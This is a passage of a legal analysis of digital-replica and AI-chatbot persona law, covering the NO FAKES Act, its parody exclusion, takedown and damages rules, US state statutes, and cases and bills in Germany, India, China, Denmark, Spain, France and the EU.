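James's lawyers faced a more difficult opponent in 2025. 404 Media's *LeBron James' Lawyers Send Cease-and-Desist to AI Company* describes their letter to the makers of a tool that people used to create videos of basketball stars, including some of James pregnant. The videos are crude, but they ridicule him, nobody could mistake them for an endorsement, and users made them. The tool's makers could raise the users' parody defence if a court allowed it, as Conway allowed Character.AI to assert its users' rights. They could not easily claim that their product was general-purpose, because it was for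 making videos of basketball players.

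## American digital-replica laws and their parody exclusions

Presley's heirs can sue Suno under a statute that Tennessee wrote with AI in mind. Most of the other plaintiffs have relied on rights that judges and legislators designed for photographs, advertisements and soundalike singers. A group of senators has been trying since 2023 to create a federal right aimed at digital replicas. Their bill, the NO FAKES Act, is in its fourth version, counting an early discussion draft, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Its main sponsors, Chris Coons (D-Delaware) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee), introduced the current version in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee amended it in June.

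The committee text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would give every individual, famous or not, a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The right would extend to non-commercial uses, so a fan who posts a song using a clone of Taylor Swift's voice could be liable even if the song is free. New York's privacy statute covers only uses for advertising or trade.

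### Voices and faces, but not words

The bill defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a sound recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. The definition applies only if the person did not perform in that work, or if someone has altered the fundamental character of their performance.

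A text-only persona seems to fall outside this definition. A chatbot that writes as Taylor Swift may capture her phrasing, but it doesn't reproduce her sound or face. "Transmission" is broad enough to include a text message, but the message would still have to represent her voice or visual likeness. A court could find that it does only by taking "voice" to mean literary style, which would be a strained reading of a law about recordings and images. The bill would therefore help neither Angwin, since Grammarly used only her name, nor a K-pop singer whose fans exchange typed messages with an imitation of him.

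Adding a picture or a sound to a bot can create a digital replica. A photorealistic AI portrait of Swift on a bot's profile page is probably a replica, as are the intimate pictures that Meta's bots produced. An ordinary photograph is not, because it isn't computer-generated. A platform might have to delete the AI portrait but could leave the bot running. A bot that speaks in her cloned voice or appears as a lifelike avatar may itself be a replica. A cartoon Swift with an enormous head would not be, because it isn't highly realistic, and neither would a human impressionist, who isn't computer-generated. Older methods of mockery therefore mostly don't need a parody exclusion.

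The bill may not cover private chats, because it applies to making a replica available "to the public" and a voice bot generates each reply for one listener. A company could argue that no reply was public. A court would more likely hold that a bot open to everyone makes the voice available to the public, since otherwise the company could sell a cloned voice to millions of customers one at a time.

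### Publishing a replica and offering a tool

The bill imposes liability for publishing or distributing a replica without permission, and for offering a product or service that makes unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual or individuals". In the second case, a plaintiff must show that the maker designed the product primarily for that purpose, that it has little other commercial use, or that the maker advertises it that way.

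An app that lets customers phone an AI clone of Taylor Swift would probably meet all three conditions. A general voice generator would not meet them just because a customer can feed it her interviews, and a safe harbour protects its maker from liability for replicas that customers publish. A tool that animates photographs does not seem to meet them either, because it is not designed to imitate particular people, although the libertarian Cato Institute warns that anyone in an old photograph could shut it down. The tool that James's lawyers objected to in 2025 is a closer case, and the answer depends on whether its makers built in or advertised replicas of named basketball players.

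The knowledge required for liability depends on who placed the material online. A platform hosting other people's uploads becomes liable only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. Anyone else is liable only if they actually know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the material is an unauthorised replica. This protects someone who shares a fake clip believing it to be real, but not a parodist, who knows that the clip is fake and that its target never agreed to it.

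Chatbot platforms do not fit these categories well. The bill's examples of user-uploaded material are videos, images and audio files, but on Character.AI the company's own model generates a persona's speech. If a court treated that speech as the company's own material, a celebrity could sue without first sending a notice, but she would have to prove that the company had actual knowledge or deliberately avoided it. Meta would struggle to deny knowledge of a talking Swift bot that its own product leader had built. Section 230 would not protect either company, because the bill is classified in its own text as intellectual property law.

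### The parody exclusion

A replica does not infringe if its use is "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". Other exclusions cover news and sports reports, documentaries and biographical works, fleeting uses, and advertisements for any of these. A biographical work loses its exclusion if the replica creates the false impression that the person took part.

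The bill names satire as well as parody, so it avoids the dispute over the target of the joke that decided the Dr. Seuss case. A cloned Swift complaining about ticket prices could qualify even though the joke is not about her. The flirtatious Swift bots would be less likely to qualify because they did not obviously comment on anything.

The Cato Institute mainly objects that the clause's terms "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" impose limits that the First Amendment does not contain. A politician could argue that a cruel video was made in bad faith or did the public no good. Cato cites Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat and co-sponsor, who told the committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". Even if it was not satire, an attack advertisement is usually criticism, which the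 same clause protects.

Courts could read both phrases more narrowly than Cato fears. "The public interest in" satire may mean the public's interest in satire generally, so that nobody has to prove the worth of an individual joke. "Bona fide" may mean only that the satire is real, which would sensibly exclude a bot that is labeled "parody" on its profile but is not otherwise satirical. But until a court rules, cautious platforms and comedians without lawyers will plan for the less generous reading.

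None of the exclusions applies if the replica depicts "sexually explicit conduct". The bill takes this term from federal criminal law, where it covers real or simulated sexual acts and lascivious display of the genitals. Images of a celebrity in lingerie or a bathtub would usually not meet that definition, and suggestive text isn't a replica. The bill does not explain the exception, but the most likely reason is that a realistic fake sex video humiliates the person in it even if no one believes it, and without the exception, its publisher could call it satire.

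The exception is easy to defend for pornography but hard to reconcile with *Hustler*. The magazine's joke about Falwell and his mother was a printed interview, but a realistic AI video of the same encounter would lose the parody exclusion. A news programme that showed the video to report on it would lose the news exclusion. The video's maker and the broadcaster could still rely on the First Amendment, which no statute can override, but they might have to fight a lawsuit to do so.

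### Who decides that a joke is a joke

Suppose somebody posts a clip from the satirical senator bot described earlier, in which his cloned voice boasts of taking sandwiches from schoolchildren. The bill would lead to the following sequence:

1. The senator sends the platform a notice. He states his good-faith belief that the clip is an unauthorised replica and that no exclusion applies.
2. The platform removes the clip as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. If it refuses, it loses its safe harbour.
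3. The person who posted the clip can send a counter-notice explaining, under penalty of perjury, why it is parody. They must sign it in person before a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. The platform may restore the clip, but not until at least 14 days after it receives the counter-notice.
5. If the senator sues, the platform has to take the clip down again, and a judge eventually considers the parody.

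The senator therefore assesses a joke at his own expense before a neutral judge makes the final decision. A clip posted two weeks before an election would stay offline until after the vote, even if the poster found a notary the same day. The platform may also decide never to restore it. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes restoration as automatic when nobody sues within 14 days, but the bill applies that timetable only to a platform that "opts to replace" the material.

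The bill does penalise careless claims. A senator who failed to consider in good faith whether the clip was parody would owe at least $25,000, as would a poster who sent a counter-notice without properly considering the matter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Tell Congress* (2026) that such penalties "lack the teeth" to deter a malicious claimant. The penalty for a false claim could cost an ordinary person a good deal, but the poster would have to sue to collect it and would need evidence of what the senator had considered before sending the notice.

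Experience with copyright partly supports the critics. The notice system resembles the one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law under which copyright owners demand removals from websites. According to the Cato Institute, studies have found that between 5 and 70 percent of copyright notices are false or improper. That range is too wide to predict the error rate for replicas, but it suggests that an unchecked system would be risky. Deciding whether a clip is satire is also harder than deciding whether it contains a particular song.

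EFF also overstates the filtering requirement when it claims that platforms would have to filter for anything that might be a digital replica. The required filter looks for later uploads that match the "digital fingerprint" of the particular file named in a notice, so a second joke in the same cloned voice would not match. Platforms that want to avoid further notices might still choose broader filters.

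Anonymous parodists would also risk being identified. A claimant could obtain a subpoena ordering the platform to name whoever posted the clip, and a court clerk would issue it without a judge weighing the claim. In June 2025, EFF called the parody exclusions in an earlier version of the bill, which had the same subpoena provision, "cold comfort" for people who cannot afford to litigate. The counter-notice added later lets those people object without a lawyer, but to use it they must accept the possibility of a federal lawsuit.

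### How the damages add up

A successful plaintiff would receive actual damages plus the defendant's profits, or the following fixed amounts if those are higher.

| Defendant | For publishing a replica | For offering a replica-making product |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
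| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or other instance, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |

A platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules would owe $5,000 for each instance of a work, up to a cap of $750,000. It would reach that cap at 150 instances, and a moderately popular video might get 150 displays within minutes. If the platform had made a good-faith effort, it would owe $25,000 for the same video.

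The Cato Institute repeats an industry calculation that about 1,300 uploads could cost a service more than $1 billion. That is nearly right for the worst kind of defendant, whose liability at the cap would pass $1 billion at 1,334 works. A compliant service would owe about $33 million for the same number.

A platform that mistakenly but on objectively reasonable grounds believes a clip is not a digital replica would owe only actual damages. There is no equivalent limit for a platform that reasonably believes a replica is satire. In a June 2026 post, EFF objected to this gap and warned that a platform that guesses wrong could owe up to $750,000 per work. The platform could argue for a lower figure because it had generally tried to comply. But it would be required to remove the clip after receiving a notice, and a claimant would argue that deliberately refusing was not an attempt to comply.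 Few platforms would take that risk to keep a user's parody online.

The calculation is much less certain for a chatbot, because the bill does not define a "work". Suppose a company that does not qualify as an online service runs a voice persona that gives 10,000 spoken replies. The company would owe $25,000 if the whole persona is one work, but $250 million if every reply is a separate work. Neither amount makes much sense, and a judge would probably look for something in between.

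The rules on legal fees also favour the plaintiff. The court must award fees to a plaintiff who wins, but a defendant who wins gets them only if the suit was not brought in good faith. A comedian who proved that a video was parody could therefore still have to pay their own legal fees. California's section 3344, by contrast, treats both sides alike.

### Why a disclaimer is no defence

Under the bill, a defendant cannot escape liability by stating that a replica was unauthorised or AI-generated. Non-affiliation disclaimers and AI disclosures are the most common notices on honest personas, and the clause covers both. A Taylor Swift voice bot could infringe even if it opened every conversation with "I am a computer program and Taylor Swift has nothing to do with me".

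The rule follows from the kind of right the senators want to create. If the injury is that Swift lost control of her voice, telling the audience that she didn't authorise the replica doesn't repair it. The disclaimer can even hurt the publisher, who is liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised, because writing "not authorised by Taylor Swift" proves that they knew.

The clause does not mention parody labels. A publisher may cite one as evidence that the satire was sincere, but the exclusion depends on how the replica is used, and a label on a bot that never mocks anyone is weak evidence. Disclosure could matter more for a biographical film, because that exclusion depends on whether the replica creates a false impression that the real person participated. An opening title explaining that the lead actor is synthetic would help to show that the replica does not create that impression.

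The committee added a similar rule for accidental resemblance. A publisher is not liable if a replica looks or sounds like a real person purely by coincidence, as long as either the person lacks public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. The usual disclaimer that any resemblance to real people is coincidental does not count as evidence of coincidence.

### The dispute in Congress

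The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Coons called the vote unanimous and said he hoped the full Senate would act soon (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that committee members described the vote as a show of goodwill towards the sponsors' work, despite continuing worries about free speech.

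Several of those members wanted changes. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) quotes Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, warning that the draft might "inadvertently chill free speech". Fellow Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and Eric Schmitt of Missouri shared his concern. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the new version was substantially better on free expression but wanted better-tailored duties for music services, video game developers and platforms that host users' material.

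EFF had asked the committee the day before not to advance the bill. It signed a letter with the American Civil Liberties Union, FIRE and others, who predicted that platforms would remove lawful speech without first checking whether it was lawful. They also argued that a background actor who signs a release on a film set could lose control of their own face for years. The bill only partly prevents this. A living person cannot sell the right outright, and a licence can last no more than ten years and must describe the intended uses. But after the licence expires, a company may keep using a replica made under it.

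RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes*, from the record companies' trade body, lists free-speech advocates among the bill's supporters, which is hard to reconcile with the signatures on that letter. Industry support is clearer. OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok, Disney, the major record labels, SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association all endorse the bill, though the association's lawyer Ben Sheffner personally favours a much narrower right. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, opposes the bill because it encourages over-removal and leaves many state laws in force.

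Blackburn answers the free-speech objection by correctly noting that the bill expressly excludes commentary, criticism, satire and parody. The strongest criticism, however, is that the takedown procedure has platforms remove a clip before anyone neutral has decided whether the exclusion applies. The sponsors' better reply is the counter-notice they added in May, though it would be more convincing if platforms had to restore a clip when the claimant didn't sue, and if the poster didn't need a notary.

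On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he asked whether the bill might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Cruz said he was happy to work with Blackburn but objected "at least as of now". Coons replied that, after hearings, technical advice and committee amendments, the bill was the "most baked, ready-to-go" AI bill there was.

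Parody was only part of the dispute. Blackburn had been negotiating to include the bill in a wider package that would override some state AI laws and add protections for children online. Raw Story reports that Cruz had told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate. The NO FAKES Act is still a proposal, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

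### Replicas of the dead, and overlap with state law

The federal right would pass to the person's heirs for ten years after the death. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness. Having a recording or film on sale would count as such use. The heirs of someone who died long ago could register soon after the law took effect, on similar conditions. George Carlin's estate could probably do so because his comedy albums are still available, and renewals could protect his voice until 2078.

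Under the bill, families would hold the right to a dead relative's digital replicas for the first ten years after the death, whether or not the person's identity had commercial value. This improves on New York's section 50-f. Sewell Setzer's mother would own the right to replicas of her son's voice until 2034 and could demand the removal of a bot that imitated his voice in calls. She would have no claim under the bill against a bot that imitated him only in text.

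The bill would leave most existing state law in place, although its sponsors present it as a national standard. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except under laws that existed on 2 January 2025. That exception would cover two California statutes and an Illinois one that took effect the day before. States could also keep making laws about sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Angwin's claims over her name would survive in any case. A company distributing a cloned voice nationwide would still have to check each older statute, including its treatment of parody.

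| State law | What it restricts | Treatment of parody |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (2024) | Unauthorised use of a name, photograph, voice or likeness; tools made mainly for such imitation | Fair use, to the extent that the First Amendment protects it |
| California, AB 1836 (2024) | Replicas of dead personalities in audiovisual works and sound recordings | Excluded, along with satire, comment, criticism and scholarship |
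| California, AB 2602 (2024) | Contract terms that let a company replace a performer with a replica | No clause, because the law concerns contracts |
| New York, section 50-f (2021) | Replicas of dead performers | Excluded, along with satire, commentary and criticism |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act as amended (2024) | Replicas in sound recordings and audiovisual works | Excluded, along with satire |

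Tennessee's ELVIS Act is the broadest of these laws. Its definition of "voice" includes any simulation that listeners can readily identify and attribute to a particular person. The simulation need not be computer-generated or highly realistic, so the definition could cover a human Presley impersonator. The act's provision on tools is also broader than that of the federal NO FAKES Act, because the tool need not target named people. A service whose main function is cloning whatever voice a customer uploads would therefore face a greater risk of liability in Tennessee than under the NO FAKES Act.

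Tennessee's parody clause protects satire and parody only to the extent that the First Amendment already does, so it helps defendants less than its list of protected uses suggests. A defendant still has to argue the constitutional question, and a court still has to choose among the competing tests. California's AB 1836 comes closer to the clear exemption that Sheffner wants, because it covers uses "for purposes of" satire or parody without requiring them to be bona fide or in the public interest.

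AB 1836 also makes a case like Carlin's harder to defend. The older California statute exempted audiovisual works, which might have protected the *Dudesy* special. Since January 2025, someone who distributes a replica of a dead personality in such a work without the heirs' consent owes at least $10,000. The podcast's hosts would now have to rely on the satire exclusion, and they would have a reasonable argument because the special joked about current events. The estate would reply that the new jokes were ordinary stand-up comedy in a stolen voice, and that using a dead comedian to tell jokes is not satire.

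When New York's section 50-f took effect in 2021, it prohibited replicas of dead performers in scripted works only if they were likely to deceive the public into thinking the use was authorised. A replica did not count as likely to deceive if the credits carried a conspicuous disclaimer. Under the NO FAKES Act, the same disclaimer would not be a defence. In December 2025 New York amended the section to strengthen the heirs' right to refuse consent. Because the amendment came after January 2025, the federal bill might override whatever it added for expressive works.

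AB 2602 protects living performers who might consent to replicas too readily. A contract term that lets a replica do work the performer would have done in person is unenforceable if the term does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement covering replicas. New York and Illinois have similar laws. These laws partly address the civil-liberties groups' concern about background actors, but not their concern about people who click through a platform's terms of service, because those people are not being hired to perform.

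The newest state laws cover synthetic performers in advertisements. New York's came into force in June 2026, and California enacted one in September 2026. New York requires advertisers who know that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer to disclose it conspicuously, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The New York law covers only invented performers whom nobody would recognise as a particular real performer, so it would not apply to the false LeBron James in the Bron advertisement.

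## How other legal systems treat AI imitations and parody

No American court appears to have decided whether a chatbot that imitates a real person violates that person's rights. Judges in India and China have ruled on this question, although the Indian rulings are provisional. A German publisher has paid compensation for printing a chatbot's words as an interview. These disputes depended on personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and privacy as well as the commercial value of their identity.

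### The invented Schumacher interview

In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* published a fake interview with Michael Schumacher, using answers taken from Character.AI. The cover showed a smiling picture of him with the words "Michael Schumacher, the first interview!" Schumacher, a seven-time Formula One champion, suffered a serious brain injury while skiing in December 2013, and his family has kept his condition private ever since. According to GPFans, the article quoted him as saying that he could stand by himself and "even slowly walk a few steps".

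The cover also carried the line "it sounds deceptively real", as theScore's *Schumacher's family wins case against publisher over fake AI interview* reports. An attentive reader might have taken this as a warning, but it also promoted the interview. The magazine disclosed only at the end of the article that AI had generated the interview, according to Mezha's *Michael Schumacher’s family receives compensation for interview generated by artificial intelligence* (2024).

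The publisher, Funke, apologised, dismissed the editor and paid the family 200,000 euros. GPFans reports that the Munich labour court ordered the payment, while Cyprus Mail's *Schumacher’s family win compensation for AI interview* (2024) refers to a judgment and a settlement. Labour courts hear disputes between employers and their staff, and this one was dealing with the editor's dismissal, so most likely the family settled with Funke and the sum became public during the editor's case. If so, no court has explained how the late disclosure affected the family's claim.

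German courts compensated two women over invented interviews decades before AI could generate them, without requiring either to show that she would have sold a real one. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an award of 15,000 marks to Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an interview a magazine had invented. In the 1990s Princess Caroline of Monaco won 180,000 marks (about 92,000 euros) for several stories, including an invented interview, after the Federal Court of Justice held that compensation should deter publishers who invade someone's privacy to sell copies.

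*Die Aktuelle* could hardly have called its article a parody, because it did not mock anyone. A clear notice on the cover would have removed the deception, but the magazine would still have published made-up claims about a sick man's health.

### Chatbots of actors in India

India has no right-of-publicity statute, but its judges have built the right from privacy, trademark law and the constitution. In 2024, the actor Jackie Shroff relied on it against online shops, social media accounts and an unlicensed AI chatbot that imitated him. Judge Narula (2024) granted an interim order in *Jaikishan Kakubhai Saraf alias Jackie Shroff v. The Peppy Store & Ors*. It barred several defendants, including those behind the chatbot, from using Shroff's name, voice or image "for any commercial purpose" without his consent (Bar and Bench, *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Jackie Shroff*).

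Shroff also asked Narula to block a humorous video, but Narula declined to do so before hearing from its creator. The creator had edited footage of Shroff in the "Thug Life" style, an internet joke format that celebrates a moment of bravado with music and graphics. Narula was concerned that an order would discourage other people from making such videos, and noted that many young people earn a living from them. In a 2010 case about dolls resembling the singer Daler Mehndi, the same court had suggested that caricature and parody may not infringe a celebrity's right at all.

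The order in Shroff's case therefore shows that an Indian judge will consider humour, but it doesn't establish how much humour a chatbot would need. The "Thug Life" video commented on something Shroff had done, whereas a chatbot imitating him produces words he never said, with or without a joke.

In a later case against a much larger chatbot company, the actress Sonakshi Sinha sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, and other companies over bots that let users chat as if with her. Some produced obscene content, according to Verdictum. On 20 March 2026, Justice Jyoti Singh of the Delhi High Court followed the Shroff order and granted interim relief. According to BananaIP's *Sonakshi Sinha Secures Interim Relief Against AI Chatbots*, she found that the AI content and unlicensed merchandise created a false impression of endorsement. An Indian plaintiff can obtain such an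 order by showing a case that seems sound at first sight, so the companies may still raise a parody defence at trial.

### The Beijing companion app

The Chinese case deals most directly with a persona that users build themselves. A company's mobile bookkeeping app let users create "AI companions", and many users gave theirs the name and picture of the same public figure, identified only as He. The company recommended the virtual He to other users and provided a "training" system that let users make its conversation more lifelike, according to American Legal Blogger's *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI Related Cases Part II* (2026).

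The Beijing Internet Court held that the app had infringed He's rights in his name and image. It also held that the app had violated his broader personality interests, meaning his freedom and dignity, because users could copy his whole personality and assign him a relationship with them. The company argued that users had supplied the material, but the court found that the company was not a neutral host because it had designed the functions and algorithms that organised their contributions. The court ordered the company to apologise and pay about 200,000 yuan, part of it for emotional distress.

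That argument would have had a better chance in an American court under Section 230. China's Supreme People's Court later chose the ruling as a model case, China Justice Observer reports. Model cases guide other judges but do not bind them.

The Beijing court extended the same protection to voices in April 2024 in *Yin v Company A and Others*, according to a summary by WIPO (2025), the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Yin was a voice actor whose recordings were used to build a text-to-speech product. The court held that permission to use the recordings did not include permission to clone the voice, and awarded Yin 250,000 yuan. The facts are close to those in the New York suit against Lovo, but in that case the defendant ran out of money before the plaintiffs could collect a judgment.

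### Parody in European copyright law

The leading European definition of parody comes from a dispute over a comic book. In January 2011 Johan Deckmyn, a politician in the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, handed out calendars at a reception in Ghent. The cover imitated a 1961 drawing from the Belgian comic *Suske en Wiske*, in which a man scatters coins to a crowd. On the calendar, the man was the mayor of Ghent, and the people collecting the coins were veiled or had dark skin. The heirs of the comic's creator, Willy Vandersteen, sued for copyright infringement.

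In *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a parody has two essential characteristics:

1. It evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it.
2. It expresses humour or mockery.

The court held that a parody need not be original in any other way, mock the work it borrows from or name its source. Deckmyn could therefore use a comic to attack a mayor, whereas an American court following *Campbell* would have asked why he needed that comic. National judges must still balance the parodist's freedom of expression against the copyright owner's interests. The court added that if the calendar conveyed a discriminatory message, Vandersteen's heirs had a legitimate interest in keeping his work from being associated with it.

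*Deckmyn* is a ruling on an exception to copyright, and EU law has no general right in a person's likeness that the exception could apply to. If a Belgian comedian built a bot from a photographer's portrait of an actor, the exception might excuse copying the photograph, but the actor could still sue under Belgian personality law. The judge in that suit could draw on *Deckmyn* but would not have to follow it.

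The requirement of a noticeable difference is the hardest to apply to AI personas. A comic-book cover can look different from the original, but an accurate voice clone sounds exactly like the person. The difference would have to be in what the clone says, such as a senator's bot boasting about taking sandwiches from children. A flirtatious bot of a pop singer might meet the first condition but would fail the second, because it is neither funny nor mocking. The concern about association is stronger for a person than for a comic book, because an audience may think the person holds the views expressed.

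### Denmark's bill

Denmark is trying to add a parody exception for likenesses to its Copyright Act. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the act had no general exception for parody, caricature and pastiche until 2024, and that the Danish Supreme Court had earlier relied on an unwritten parody principle in a case about the Little Mermaid statue. The culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would add section 73a, which prohibits making realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without consent.

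The Danish protection would cover everybody, including foreigners, and last until 50 years after death. It would apply whether or not the imitation makes money. "Physical characteristics" means appearance, voice and the like, so the section would not cover a text-only persona, and neither would the American NO FAKES Act. Denmark's criminal code already gives some protection against such a persona. It punishes improper impersonation using somebody's name and picture with a fine or up to six months in prison, though parody may count as proper, particularly when the target is well known.

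Section 73a would not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power or social criticism. This list is broader than the copyright exception, and it does not require a noticeable difference. But an imitation would lose the exception if it were misinformation that could seriously endanger somebody's rights or essential interests. The ministry's examples of those interests include life, health, property and reputation. Most good satire threatens a reputation, so its protection would depend largely on how "misinformation" is interpreted. If the word covers only claims that people might believe, the exception would protect the sandwich joke but not an invented vote to close a hospital.

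The draft does not define the word. Justitia, a Danish think tank, warned that this could make the rules on satire unclear. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question, put Justitia's concern to the minister and asked whether the government had documented any case of deepfakes threatening Danish democracy.

Section 73a is mainly meant to get imitations removed. It carries no criminal penalty, and the draft extended the Copyright Act's compensation rule to a parallel right for performers but not to this section. Once an unauthorised imitation is illegal, a victim can report it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That procedure protects borderline jokes better than the American bill does. A notice removes a platform's immunity only if a careful reader could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The platform must also give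 the poster reasons for a removal and consider a complaint, without requiring a notary.

Most Danish parties agreed on the plan in June 2025. The draft was supposed to take effect on 1 July 2026, but culture minister Zenia Stampe did not introduce the bill until 8 October 2026. It keeps the satire exception and the misinformation limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Parliament does not appear to have voted yet, but Stampe hopes the law will apply from the new year.

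Someone turned a photograph from the Danish culture minister's profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. In B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), she accepted that such a video might say "satire" at the end or appear on a satire page, but still found it a violation to see her own body and face manipulated. She wants the courts to decide when satire is an excuse for something illegal, though she admits this will be difficult.

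### Spain, France and the label as a condition

In January 2026, Spain's cabinet approved a draft law on honour, privacy and a person's own image. It would make it unlawful to use AI-generated images or voices of people for commercial or advertising purposes without their consent. Creative, satirical or fictional uses of public figures would be allowed if they were clearly labelled as AI-generated. A satirical political deepfake could therefore lose its protection if it lacked a label.

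The Spanish government approved the bill on second reading on 7 July 2026, allowing it to go to parliament, according to Ara's *The Spanish government approves the law* (2026). The law firm ECIJA's *Spain* explains that the bill needs an absolute majority in the final vote because it is an organic law, a category Spain uses for fundamental rights. It does not appear to have passed.

France already has a similar criminal offence. It covers publishing AI-generated images or speech of a person without their consent, but only if the artificial origin is neither obvious nor expressly stated, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). A French publisher can therefore avoid the offence by labelling the fake or making it plainly absurd. The person imitated can still bring a civil claim for invasion of privacy.

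### The EU's disclosure duty

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure whether or not the person imitated consented. Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires a chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Its fourth paragraph requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in the course of their work to disclose that the content is artificial. This duty does not cover deepfakes made purely for private amusement. National authorities can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label*.

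A deepfake under the act is an image, recording or video. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* lists the four conditions into which the European Commission (2026) divided the definition in its July 2026 guidelines. The content must appreciably resemble its subject; the subject must exist or be something that plausibly could; the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event; and the foreseeable audience must be able to mistake the content for the real thing. An obvious cartoon would not qualify. The threshold is lower when the audience includes children, which matters for platforms popular with teenagers.

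The notice must normally be visible or audible when a person first encounters the deepfake. A lighter duty applies to works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, perhaps in the opening titles instead of across the picture. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the Commission reads this exception strictly. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations*, on the draft guidelines, infers from "evidently" that any ambiguity would exclude a work. That would disadvantage deadpan satire, which depends on the audience not recognising it immediately.

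A parody label alone does not meet the disclosure duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, so a persona in Europe needs an AI disclosure even where, under *Deckmyn*, a parody need not name its source. Article 50 does not give the person imitated a right to stop the imitation.

The deepfake rule would not have covered *Die Aktuelle*'s fabrication, which was text. The act separately requires disclosure of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which a publisher takes editorial responsibility. A magazine with an editor would normally qualify for this exemption, so the Schumacher family would still depend on the personality right that Soraya used.

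### Commercial use, dignity and a free bot

New York judges first consider whether a use is commercial. The Indian orders also refer to commercial exploitation, though obscene content influenced the Sinha case. German and Chinese judges first consider the person's dignity and control over how others portray them. Since 2021, China's Civil Code has protected a person's image even when the user seeks no profit, and its list of permitted uses does not mention parody.

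A focus on dignity does not always favour the person depicted. In 2006 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for the car-rental company Sixt, which had used a picture of Oskar Lafontaine in an advertisement mocking his abrupt resignation as finance minister. The court denied him a licence fee because the advertisement commented on a political event and did not suggest that he endorsed the company. Samsung, by contrast, lost in *White* over its robot advertisement.

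German courts are stricter than US courts about satire that humiliates people. In 1987 the Constitutional Court upheld a cartoonist's conviction for drawing the Bavarian premier Franz Josef Strauss as a copulating pig, holding that the drawings attacked the core of his dignity. A year later the US Supreme Court protected *Hustler*'s joke about Falwell and his mother.

Suppose somebody offers a free bot with the cloned voice of a living television presenter and a realistic copy of his face. The bot is labelled "AI parody", has no advertisements, and portrays him as vain and lazy. The results below are predictions, and the Danish one assumes the bill passes as drafted.

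| Legal system | Effect of being free | Effect of the label | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Probably decisive | Little needed | Lawful |
| India | Helps considerably | Helps to rebut false endorsement | Probably lawful, unless obscene |
| Germany | Minor | Helps if users see it in time | Lawful unless it degrades him or misleads users |
| China | Minor | Little | Probably infringes |
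| Denmark, under the bill | None | Some evidence of satire | Lawful if mainly satire and not dangerous misinformation |

The first result depends on who offers the bot. If a large platform used it to attract visitors to its paid services, the presenter could argue that it served trade even though nobody paid to chat. The Chinese prediction is also uncertain. The Beijing companion app was affectionate, not satirical, and a judge might be more lenient toward mockery of a public figure. But the app's imitation of a whole personality was enough to infringe, and an unflattering imitation would injure the presenter's dignity more.

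In Germany the label might not cover everything the bot says. A business magazine illustrated an article with a picture of Ron Sommer, then head of Deutsche Telekom, sitting on a crumbling company logo, and its designers stretched his head by about 5 percent. In 2005 the Constitutional Court held that readers could recognise the picture as satire but could not tell that the designers had altered his face, and that freedom of opinion did not protect the hidden change. By the same reasoning, users may understand that the presenter's bot is a parody and still believe it when it mentions in passing that his employer once suspended him for drinking.

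## What a label or disclaimer changes in law

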